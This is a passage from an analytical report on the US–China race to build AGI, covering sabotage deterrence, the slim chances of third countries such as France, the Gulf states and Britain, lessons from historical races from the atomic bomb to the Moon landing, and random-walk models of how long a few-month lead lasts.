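The CNAS report attracted most attention for its advice on what to do if China were about to build AGI first. It recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and preparations to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China succeeded. The passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* are more careful than the article itself, which made the report sound like a call for air strikes. In those passages, Stokes thinks a cyberattack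 might not provoke large-scale retaliation and describes missiles and bombs as the most dangerous option.

China still responded furiously. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but unlike China, neither country has nuclear weapons.

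That difference is the main reason to doubt that either side would bomb the other. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues also point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the balance of power shift. They think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

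In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They argue that a country making an open bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to disable its projects, and that this would deter it from trying. For that to work, each side would have to know how close the other was to dominance, and a government that guessed wrong could attack too early or too late.

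Sabotage would change which country was first only if it delayed the leading country by more than that country's lead. Destroying a finished model is difficult, because its owner can keep copies of the weights in several places. Disabling the chips would work better, but American chips are spread across many sites and owners. China has fewer chips, so a successful attack of the same size would probably hurt it more. China also has more to gain from sabotaging the United States, since it is behind.

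A covert cyberattack is the most plausible form of sabotage, partly because the victim might not be sure who did it. If it corrupted a training run, it might delay a laboratory by several weeks. Other American laboratories would carry on, so a single attack would be unlikely to end the United States' lead unless OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all vulnerable in the same way.

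## Whether a third country could be first

A third country could build the first human-level AGI, but something unusual would have to happen. The United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI compute, and no other country has a frontier model. The best model from elsewhere, France's Mistral Large 4, was between four and fourteen months behind the frontier when it came out in October 2026, depending on the scale used.

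### Chips in other countries

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025, according to Europe 2031. The Indian news site ABP Live puts India's share at 1.6%. That leaves roughly 11% for all other third countries, including the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Canada, though these figures come from different counts. The United States received about 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026, so the share held by other countries was probably shrinking.

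The table compares what each place has now with what companies and governments have announced. The last column assumes that they build all of it by 2031, the year for which *Europe 2031* forecasts a world total of about 370 GW.

| Country or region | AI compute there now | Announced capacity | Share of world total in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including the UK | about 5% of the world's | 21 GW | 5.7% |
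| India | 1.6% of the world's | 5 GW | 1.4% |
| United Arab Emirates | no reliable figure | 5 GW | 1.4% |
| South Korea | no major known site in June 2026 | 4 GW | 1.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | no reliable figure | 3.5 GW | 0.9% |
| Japan | marginal in 2025 | several sites of a few hundred megawatts | probably under 1% |

Nobody seems to have a good figure for Russia. It can't be large, because the United States and its allies stopped selling Russia advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

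Voronoi (2025) ranks the Emirates second in the world in AI computing power, but it apparently counts planned sites as if they were running. It lists more than 23 million H100-equivalents on about 188,000 chips, which is over 120 per chip, while one of Nvidia's GB200 chips is worth about 2.5. Epoch AI's 2025 list of AI clusters includes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi at about 20 million H100-equivalents and an OpenAI site on the same campus at 2.5 million, neither due before 2029.

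Europe is at a disadvantage partly because it is slow to build data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) calculate in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, a bigger loss than if its electricity price doubled. Germany has the longest delays of the countries they compare. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

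### Who controls those chips

Many of the chips in third countries belong to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. Chinese owners had about 10%. The remaining 19% includes the chips of other American companies, such as xAI, so companies from third countries own considerably less than 19%. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reports that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

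An AGI trained at the Abu Dhabi campus could well be American. An Emirati company, G42, is building the campus, but Epoch's list gives its users as G42 and several American companies. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between hosting a company's headquarters and hosting its factories for 47 countries and territories, and point out that neither is enough to give a government control.

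Even the chips that other countries own come mostly from one American supplier, Nvidia. The research firm Counterpoint looked at more than 170 language models from 55 countries outside the United States and China, and found that Nvidia had a 92% share of the projects (세계일보's *엔비디아, 소버린 AI 점유율 92%…‘국가 AI’ 시장도 장악*). The US government could therefore slow almost any of these projects by refusing export licences, as it has done to China.

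### The best models from elsewhere

Mistral, a Paris company, unveiled Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on October 6, 2026. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model significantly outperforms any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. Artificial Analysis ranked Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China.

The scores in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* allow a rough estimate of how far Large 4 lags behind American models. It scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, between two Chinese models, Kimi K3 (44) and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (36). Based on how far those Chinese models lagged at release, American companies had reached K3's level on this index by early June and the original V4 Pro's by about mid-February. Large 4 was therefore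 between four and eight months behind. Chinese models lag further on Epoch's index, so if the three models rank in the same order there, the range would be seven to fourteen months.

(Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder version of its index. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page gives the finished model 26 on the new version and the preview 25, so the lower numbers don't mean that the model got worse.)

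Mistral advertises Large 4's hacking skills more than its other abilities. Large 4 scored 82% on one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, higher than any other model listed. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on the same test after refusing some of the tasks, so the ranking partly reflects refusals. On another hacking test, Large 4 scored 16% and Astra scored 37%.

Mistral trained Large 4 on impressively little hardware. It used 3,800 Nvidia chips (Gerke's *Large 4*), while OpenAI used more than 100,000 for Astra. Mistral's own data centre south of Paris was planned with 18,000 chips (The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute*), or about 45,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

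Other countries' models are mostly for local or specialised use. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* lists Naver's HyperCLOVA X, which is tuned for the Korean market; the Emirates' Falcon, which focuses on Arabic and small devices; and Canada's Cohere, which sells private systems to businesses. Large 4 ranks above everything else from outside the two leaders, so these models are presumably further behind them than Large 4 is.

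South Korea had nine notable language models in 2025, compared with 104 for the United States, 62 for China and six for Europe, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which uses Epoch's data. But a model can be notable without being close to the frontier. South Korean companies and the government have also been promised 260,000 Nvidia chips, according to 세계일보's *글로벌 존재감 키우는 ‘韓 AI’*. If those are GB200s, they are equivalent to about 650,000 H100s, which is well under half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and several companies will share them.

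Japan's Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos by using American laboratories' models interchangeably. It therefore depends on companies that the US government can command. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (이 (2026), in *'AI 주권'시대...K-AI 생태계 구축 전략 시급*). A system like Sakana's could be the first AGI only if the combination reached human level before any of the American models in it did, and if the US government did not cut off access to those models.

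### A new method that needs little compute

A third country has the best chance of being first if AGI depends more on a new idea than on chips. By MacroPolo's count, about 30% of top-tier AI researchers worked outside the United States and China in 2022. If compute didn't matter and every researcher were equally likely to have the idea, third countries would have about a 30% chance of finding it first.

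The inventors would then have to keep their method secret or get from discovery to AGI within a few months. An American laboratory that understood the method might need about three months to train a model with it, and could use far more chips. A small team could do either, but a team that needs to raise money or rent a lot of hardware usually has to tell somebody what it has found.

Compute also helps people find ideas. Europe has 5% of the world's compute, and the United States has 72%. By Cotra's square-root formula, Europe would therefore make discoveries at only 26% of the American rate even if it had as many researchers as the United States.

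There are some signs that people outside the United States and China are trying to build human-level AI. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company in Paris because he thinks language models are the wrong route to it. Mistral's small training run is weaker evidence, since it shows that a company can follow the frontier cheaply, which Moonshot had already shown.

### A pooled project of several states

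If every country except the United States and China had pooled the AI chips on its territory at the end of 2025, their joint project would have had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 2 million in China. With as many researchers as the United States, the project would make discoveries at half the American rate by the same formula, which would leave it some chance of being first.

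The governments would have to seize chips from American companies, and Nvidia would probably not be allowed to sell the governments any more. Europe alone has about a million H100-equivalents, many of them also American-owned. The governments would have to agree on who pays, where the machines go and who controls the result. They would then have to overtake laboratories that release a new model every few months.

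The closest project under way is much smaller. France and the Emirates plan a one-gigawatt data centre in France, which Epoch's list links to Mistral. It would hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, but not until 2028, when Nvidia should be making nearly 100 million a year. Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious European policy that would triple the continent's share of compute to 15% by 2031. Most of the new capacity would arrive in 2030 or 2031, so it could affect who builds AGI first only if AGI took that long.

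The Carnegie paper proposes a larger coalition of democracies that would pool sites, electricity, capital and supply chains. The United States would be a member and would presumably lead the research, so this plan would make an American AGI more likely.

### A Gulf state buying chips and staff

Gulf states have the money and can build quickly. The Emirates and the United States top Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's ranking of places to build data centres, largely because big projects move fastest there. Moonshot built Kimi K3 with about 300 employees, so a government that could hire 300 excellent people might not need a large research industry.

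A Gulf state would need Washington to keep allowing chip sales to it while it competed with American companies. So far the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have mostly hosted data centers and invested in AI. Humain, a Saudi company, planned to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which is enough to train a good model, but Humain would not be outspending OpenAI. Neither country has hired a team that could plausibly lead the field.

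War in the Gulf makes the plan riskier. A month after Iran struck Amazon's data centres there, Epoch AI warned that the conflict could disrupt the region's investment in AI. In the Carnegie model, a delay of a year and a half would drop the Emirates from first to fourth in the ranking.

### A laboratory moving abroad

An American laboratory might leave the United States if Congress banned superintelligence or the government tried to take it over. The move would change which country was first only if the laboratory transferred its headquarters, its model weights and control of its research.

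The US government would have strong reasons to stop an American laboratory from moving abroad, and the June order to Anthropic suggests that it would act quickly. The laboratory would also leave most of its chips behind. None of the leading American companies appears to be preparing to move.

Staff could leave more easily than companies. If a ban passed, several hundred researchers might move to London, Paris or Abu Dhabi within a year and start again with what they knew. They would need new chips, but their American rivals would have stopped. This is the most plausible version of the route, but it depends on a ban that looks unlikely before 2029.

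### The two leaders stopping by agreement

If the United States and China both stopped, a third country would need to catch up with them and then make the remaining progress to AGI. Mistral would need roughly 7 to 14 months to reach the October 2026 frontier on Epoch's scale, assuming it could match the leaders' old pace without new models to learn from.

The agreement would also have to let third countries keep developing AI. That seems very unlikely, because if the American and Chinese governments were frightened enough to stop their own companies, they would hardly let a French or Emirati company continue. The United States could cut off its supply of Nvidia chips, and China could restrict its supply of electrical equipment. There is little sign that the two governments will even stop their own companies, since none of the agreements that Trump and Xi have reached limits training.

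### The United Kingdom

Whether Britain is one of the strongest candidates or one of the weakest depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. Under the rule that a system belongs to the country whose law governs its developer, the laboratory is American because Alphabet controls it.

Without DeepMind, Britain looks much like the rest of Europe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes Britain's role in AI computing as marginal. MUFG credits the country with only two notable language models in 2025, presumably counting DeepMind's models as American. Britain has 2.7 million installed servers, more than Germany or France, but that figure includes ordinary servers, and the United States has 33.4 million.

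If DeepMind counts as British, Britain has a laboratory that could realistically be first. If Google had a 15% chance of building AGI before anyone else, counting DeepMind as British would move those 15 percentage points from the United States to Britain, far more than all the other routes in this section combined. Britain's chance therefore depends more on the rule for assigning laboratories to countries than on any evidence about British chips or companies.

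Alphabet could make DeepMind British by selling it or spinning it off, but Alphabet has no obvious reason to do so, and the laboratory would then need another source of chips. The British government could obstruct DeepMind's work in London, which might delay Google but wouldn't give Britain control of the model weights.

### The combined chance

The chance that a third country builds AGI first is probably about 2%, counting DeepMind as American. This is a judgement, and any figure from 1% to 5% seems defensible.

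The low-compute method accounts for about half of the chance that a third country is first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI comes from a method that needs few chips, a 30% chance that someone outside the two leading countries finds it, and a 30% chance that they finish before anyone copies them. Multiplying these gives 0.9%. The other figures in the table are cruder guesses.

| Route | Rough chance |
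|---|---|
| New method that needs little compute | 0.9% |
| Laboratory or its staff moving abroad | 0.4% |
| Gulf state buying chips and staff | 0.3% |
| Both leaders stopping | 0.3% |
| Pooled project of several states | 0.2% |

The total would be higher if AGI were ten years away. France and the Gulf states would have time to finish their data centres, and an American ban or a treaty with China would be easier to imagine. If AGI arrives by 2028, only the first route has much chance of working in time.

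## Earlier technology races and how well they were predicted

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb before any other country did, but the United States and the Soviet Union both had one first. Early leaders also fell behind in several other technology races of the twentieth century. Observers often overestimated or underestimated the other side's progress by years.

### Britain's early lead in the atomic bomb

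In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. A French physicist had estimated 44 tons the year before. A British committee code-named MAUD developed their idea into a plan. In July 1941 it judged that ten kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. By September, Churchill and his military chiefs had approved the project.

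The American effort was then a poorly run committee with little money. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that its head filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and his lobbying helped persuade Washington to take the bomb seriously.

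President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead. Within a year they found that they had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. The minister in charge warned that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". The Americans admitted British scientists to their project only after an agreement in August 1943, and Britain didn't test its own bomb until October 1952, seven years after the United States.

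Britain's MAUD committee got the physics roughly right but badly underestimated the cost. It expected a uranium plant to cost $20 million, but by Ord's calculation the American plants cost more than 40 times that. Britain's lead in ideas didn't last long against the United States, which could spend $1.8 billion in all and employ about 125,000 people at the peak.

The United States has both the best AI models and about seven times China's compute, so this precedent favours it. A Chinese laboratory that made the key discovery first would be in Britain's position, unless it could build AGI before the Americans understood the discovery.

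### The overestimated German project

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and their government was funding research on it by April 1939, months before Roosevelt heard about the possibility of a bomb. As late as October 1940, the two countries' reactor experiments were comparable, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. In January 1941, a German physicist made an error that led his colleagues to rule out graphite, the material the Americans would use in their first reactor. American scientists had just begun to keep their results secret, so the Germans couldn't find the mistake by reading journals. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a working reactor in December 1942, while the Germans still had none when their country surrendered in May 1945.

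American officials believed until 1944 that the German atomic bomb project was well ahead of theirs, according to Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the research in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no progress, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wouldn't treat a lack of evidence as proof that it had stalled. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found strong evidence that the Germans had never got beyond research.

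Groves's caution was reasonable, given what a German bomb would have meant. Still, American fear peaked in 1942, just as Germany was deciding that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The fear was also useful to people who wanted more money for the American project. American AI companies have similarly used the race with China to argue against regulation.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

After World War II, the Americans underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested their first on August 29, 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

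The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb had become worse as its analysts did more work. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and then moved towards the later date. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memo to President Truman, records that the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence staffs of the State Department, Army and Air Force agreed with it.

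The table shows some of the forecasts that Steury and Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected.

| Forecaster | When | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 | about 2 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | about 1947 | about 2 years too early |
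| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 | about 2 years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months too late |
| CIA | August 1949 | mid-1953 | almost 4 years too late |

Gordin points out that the people with the most access to secrets tended to make the least accurate predictions about the Soviet atomic bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that the Soviet Union could build the factories after being ruined by war. He was right about the obstacles but didn't account for Stalin's power to force the whole economy to serve the project. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought more highly of them than Groves did.

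The CIA's estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb also relied heavily on uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and Western export controls were supposed to keep out the equipment for processing it. In early 1947, a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping out 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't be running a project of that size because they believed the Soviets didn't have the ore. But Soviet miners had been digging usable lower-grade ore in the Urals since 1946 at the latest.

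In both the Soviet case and China's today, analysts measured a scarce input (uranium then, chips now), knew that export controls restricted it, and then saw the rival produce more than the input seemed to allow. Kimi K3's test scores are today's equivalent of the calcium shipments, and the CIA's mistake is a reason to take them seriously. But the uranium shortage did slow the Soviets down. Analysts are also better informed today, because anyone can download K3 and test it, whereas no American could inspect a Soviet reactor.

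### What espionage saved

Spies probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. Ord gives that as the usual estimate, and in 1950 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission gave the same figure for the physicist Klaus Fuchs alone (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). The historian David Holloway says spying saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995).

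In 1943 the Soviets learned from stolen documents that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, which they could use in a bomb. Their own physicists had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium with graphite or heavy water, which doesn't work without enriched uranium. Once they knew a better arrangement existed, they found it almost immediately. Fuchs later sent the Soviets the detailed design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and they copied it for their first test.

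Without the spies, the Soviet test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951. The CIA's most probable date would still have been two to three years too late, so espionage explains at most about half of its error. Groves wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even with complete American blueprints, according to War on the Rocks. According to a RAND report described in TIME, however, the Americans should have been surprised that the Soviets took so long.

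The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most useful secret about the atomic bomb, that it could work, and Stalin expanded his programme immediately afterwards. AI companies behind the leader similarly learn what is possible from every successful release, without stealing anything. The Soviets took four years to catch up because they had to build an entire industry, whereas a Chinese laboratory that already has chips and engineers needs only months.

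### The hydrogen bomb

Historians still disagree about which country had the first hydrogen bomb, because they define it differently. In November 1952 the United States exploded a device with the force of more than ten million tons of TNT. It weighed about 80 tons, mostly because of its refrigeration equipment, and was too heavy for any aircraft to carry. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that an aircraft could drop. It was less than a twentieth as powerful as the American device, and only about a fifth of its energy came from fusion, the reaction that distinguishes a hydrogen bomb from an ordinary atomic one.

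American experts have usually said that the Soviet device wasn't a true hydrogen bomb, because it lacked the two-stage design that allows almost unlimited power. The Soviets didn't test a two-stage bomb until November 1955. But Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, note that the American device got the same share of its energy from fusion as the Soviet one. They also show that the argument was partly political, because a Soviet lead would have supported the Americans who said their own government had wasted time.

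The same kind of dispute is likely over AGI. Its definition is much less settled, and each country would have a motive to prefer the definition that its own system met first.

### Sputnik and the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States had announced its own satellite plan two years earlier, and launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik. The shock of Sputnik led Americans to overestimate how many missiles the Soviets had. US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, after seeing satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of launchers in place to between 10 and 25.

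The Soviets were also first to put a person in orbit, in April 1961. Eight days later, Kennedy asked in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961) whether there was any space programme "in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that the United States had little hope of being first with a laboratory in space, but an "excellent chance" of landing people on the Moon first. He reasoned that a Moon landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviets' best, and that neither country was likely to have one yet (*Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, 1961). Kennedy chose the Moon, and American astronauts landed there in July 1969.

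Von Braun picked the right winner, and his predicted date was only a year or two early. But he overestimated the Soviets. He thought they could launch a space laboratory in 1961 and send one person around the Moon by 1963. They launched their first space station in 1971 and never sent anyone around the Moon.

His reasoning applies to AI if AGI is still far beyond today's models. An early lead matters less when the goal requires something neither side has yet. The United States has the advantage if AGI needs ten times the present compute, because it has more chips and money. But if AGI needs a new method, today's lead in language models is weaker evidence of who will win.

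### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, translate and hold conversations. Japanese companies were already overtaking American ones in memory chips, so many people took the plan seriously. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could dominate computing through AI. The American military, the British government and the European Community started large computing programmes, partly in response.

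The Japanese researchers built much of what they had planned, including machines that used hundreds of processors at once for logical inference. But when the project ended in 1992, few people wanted the results, and the government offered the software free to anyone.

The planners had bet on programs made of explicit logical rules, running on specially designed computers. Ordinary American computers improved so fast that the special hardware lost most of its advantage. Rule-based programs also worked badly outside narrow subjects. The approach that eventually succeeded, training neural networks on large amounts of data, was only a small part of the plan.

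Japan's case is a weak reason to dismiss China, though people sometimes cite it as one. The Japanese government had to choose a method in 1982 and largely stuck with it, whereas Chinese AI companies compete with one another and quickly adopt whatever works elsewhere. The case is a better warning about a national AGI programme, in the United States or China, that commits most of its chips to one idea.

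In 2017, when China published its national AI strategy, many Americans again made the mistake of treating a government's plan as a forecast.

### Predictions about Chinese AI since 2017

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, made the best-known prediction in November 2017. He said China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030 (Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017)). The table compares his forecast with later ones and with two judgements from 2023 and 2024 about how far behind China was.

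| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Eric Schmidt | China level by 2020, ahead by 2025, dominant by 2030 | First two wrong, third open |
| September 2018 | Kai-Fu Lee, investor, in *AI Superpowers* | China ahead in consumer internet AI and level in self-driving machines within five years | Hard to score; arguably close on self-driving |
| March 2021 | US National Security Commission on AI | China could take the lead within a decade if trends continued | Open until 2031 |
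| October 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan, former US Air Force software chief | The contest with China was already over | Wrong so far |
| June 2023 | Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding | Chinese language models at least two to three years behind | Too long |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | United States two to three years ahead | Too long |

Schmidt's first two dates passed without China taking the lead. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and no Chinese company had a comparable model that year. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models were still months behind the best American ones on Epoch's index.

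Schmidt's defenders could say that his forecast was conditional, since *Google Exec* (2017), a report of the same speech, says that China would pass the United States if America didn't change its mindset. That condition makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because he could credit any American success to the warning. But the main American policy change, the chip export controls of October 2022, came two years after China was supposed to have caught up. *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (Vanian, 2020) reports that he was still giving a conditional warning in September 2020.

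The World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017) said that the United States was already behind China in AI research, even though Google researchers had published the transformer only five months earlier. The next month, CNAS's commentary *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) said that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2025, but China's plan set 2030 as the date for becoming the leading centre.

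Lee had a better argument than most. He thought the big discoveries in AI had mostly been made, and that success would depend on data, engineers and determined entrepreneurs, which China had plenty of. If he had been right about the discoveries, China might well have taken the lead. Instead, American companies developed large language models and then reasoning models.

The later judgements erred in the other direction. Schmidt put the American lead at two to three years in May 2024, when Epoch's measure of China's lag was at its peak of 14 months. Opinion seems to have followed the latest surprise, first China's plan and then ChatGPT, much as Sputnik led Americans to imagine hundreds of Soviet missiles.

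These six claims aren't a fair sample. Journalists repeat alarming forecasts more than dull ones, and Schmidt made two of the six and chaired the commission behind a third. Still, the claims show that confident statements from well-informed people have been poor evidence about this race. Today's forecasters at least have many more test results to work with.

### How far the past is a guide

The early leader has a mixed record in the five races.

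| Race | Ahead early on | First to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Britain, in 1941 | United States, 1945 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | United States in 1952 or Soviet Union in 1953, depending on the definition |
| First satellite | United States, in most Americans' view | Soviet Union, 1957 |
| Moon landing | Soviet Union, in 1961 | United States, 1969 |
| Fifth Generation computers | United States | Nobody, but the United States was still ahead in 1992 |

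The early leader won two of these five races, if the United States gets credit for the hydrogen bomb. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for how often early leaders win would run from about 5% to 85%. But they aren't a random sample. People remember the Moon race partly because the lead changed hands, and have forgotten many races in which the early leader won.

The country with more money and industry did better than the early leader. The United States had the largest economy in all five races and lost outright only the race to launch the first satellite. This is mildly encouraging for the United States in AI, but all five cases involve the same country in the same half-century, so they are weaker evidence than five independent races would be.

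The United States took about four years to overtake Britain and build the atomic bomb. It took eight years after Kennedy's 1961 memo to overtake the Soviet Union and reach the Moon. If AGI arrives in 2028, China has less time to overtake the United States than either of those projects took. But it is only a few months behind, and AI laboratories replace their best models several times a year.

Most of the earlier races were between governments, each with one main project. In AI, each country has several serious companies, so one mistake like Germany's about graphite is much less likely to stop a whole country. A company also can't take resources from the rest of the economy as easily as Stalin could, though the Chinese government could do so for it.

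In most earlier races, outsiders could tell when someone had succeeded. Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb less than a month after the test, because American aircraft had picked up its radioactive dust. An AGI inside a company's data centre would leave no similar trace for outsiders to detect.

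## What mathematical models say about a lead of a few months

Technology races have been too few to show from history alone how often a small lead lasts. Simple mathematical models can show how the chance of keeping a lead depends on its size, the time left and luck. In the most basic model, a six-month lead is fairly safe if AGI is one year away and much less safe if it is nine years away. The probabilities in these models are illustrations based on assumed numbers, not forecasts.

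### A lag that changes at random

Suppose one country is six months behind today, and each year luck lengthens or shortens the lag by about 4 months. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the uncertainty grows only with the square root of time, to 8 months after four years and 12 after nine. If the lag at the finish follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the follower's chance of being first is the chance that the lag has fallen below zero:

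Φ(−μ/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If AGI is four years away, x is −6/8, or −0.75, and about 23% of the curve lies below that. The table also covers cases where the average lag steadily shrinks or grows.

| Years until AGI | Follower's chance, no trend | Lag shrinks by a month a year | Lag grows by a month a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 23% | 40% | 11% |
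| 9 | 31% | 60% | 11% |

With no trend, the follower's chance rises towards 50% over time without reaching it. If AGI were equally likely to arrive after one, four or nine years, the follower's chance would average 20%.

A steady trend in the lag matters more the longer the race lasts, because it adds the same amount every year while random changes partly cancel out. If the lag shrinks by a month a year, the follower becomes the favourite after six years. AI-run research could instead widen the lag if the leader benefits from it first.

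Shocks that hit both countries equally don't affect the lag. If long-term memory turns out to be a harder problem than anyone expected and costs every laboratory an extra year, both countries finish a year later and in the same order. (The extra year does leave more time for other shocks.) What matters is how much the two countries' luck differs:

σ² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where σ_A and σ_B are the random changes in each country's own progress and ρ is the correlation between them. If each country's progress varies by 6 months a year and the correlation is 0.8, the lag varies by only about 4 months.

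The assumption that random changes build up over time has some support from other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used past cost data for 53 technologies to make forecasts from earlier dates and compared them with the actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as they would if each year's random change were permanent.

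Forecasters also have to estimate the trend from limited data. With m years of data, the variance of the forecast lag after T years is proportional to T + T²/m instead of T. With three years of data and an estimated trend of zero, the follower's chance of being ahead after four years would rise from 23% to 31%, and its chance after nine years would rise from 31% to 40%.

The follower is also much more likely to take the lead for a while than to be ahead at the finish. *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (2015) uses the same mathematics to calculate the chance that a lead lasts until the end of a game. Its formula works well for basketball and ice hockey, though small leads in American football are safer than it predicts. In the four-year example, the follower has a 45% chance of drawing level at some point. That is twice its chance of being ahead at the finish, because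 once the two sides are level, each is equally likely to finish ahead. So even if a Chinese model topped every ranking in 2028, an American company could still build AGI first.

A long unbroken lead is also weaker evidence of a real advantage than it looks. *Maxima of Two Random Walks* (Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Randon-Furling, 2016) compares the highest points reached by two equally matched random walks, much as one might compare each country's best model so far. Making the contest 16 times as long only halves the chance that the same walk holds the record throughout. But AI scores, unlike these walks, have a strong upward trend, which makes changes of leader more frequent. The unbroken American lead on Epoch's index is therefore better evidence of a real advantage than it would be in the paper's model.

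### Copying

The lag may not wander freely, because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this by giving the follower two sources of progress:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability between the follower and the leader, and δ is the share of that gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader moves at a steady speed ν, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, because the follower speeds up when the gap widens and slows down when it narrows.

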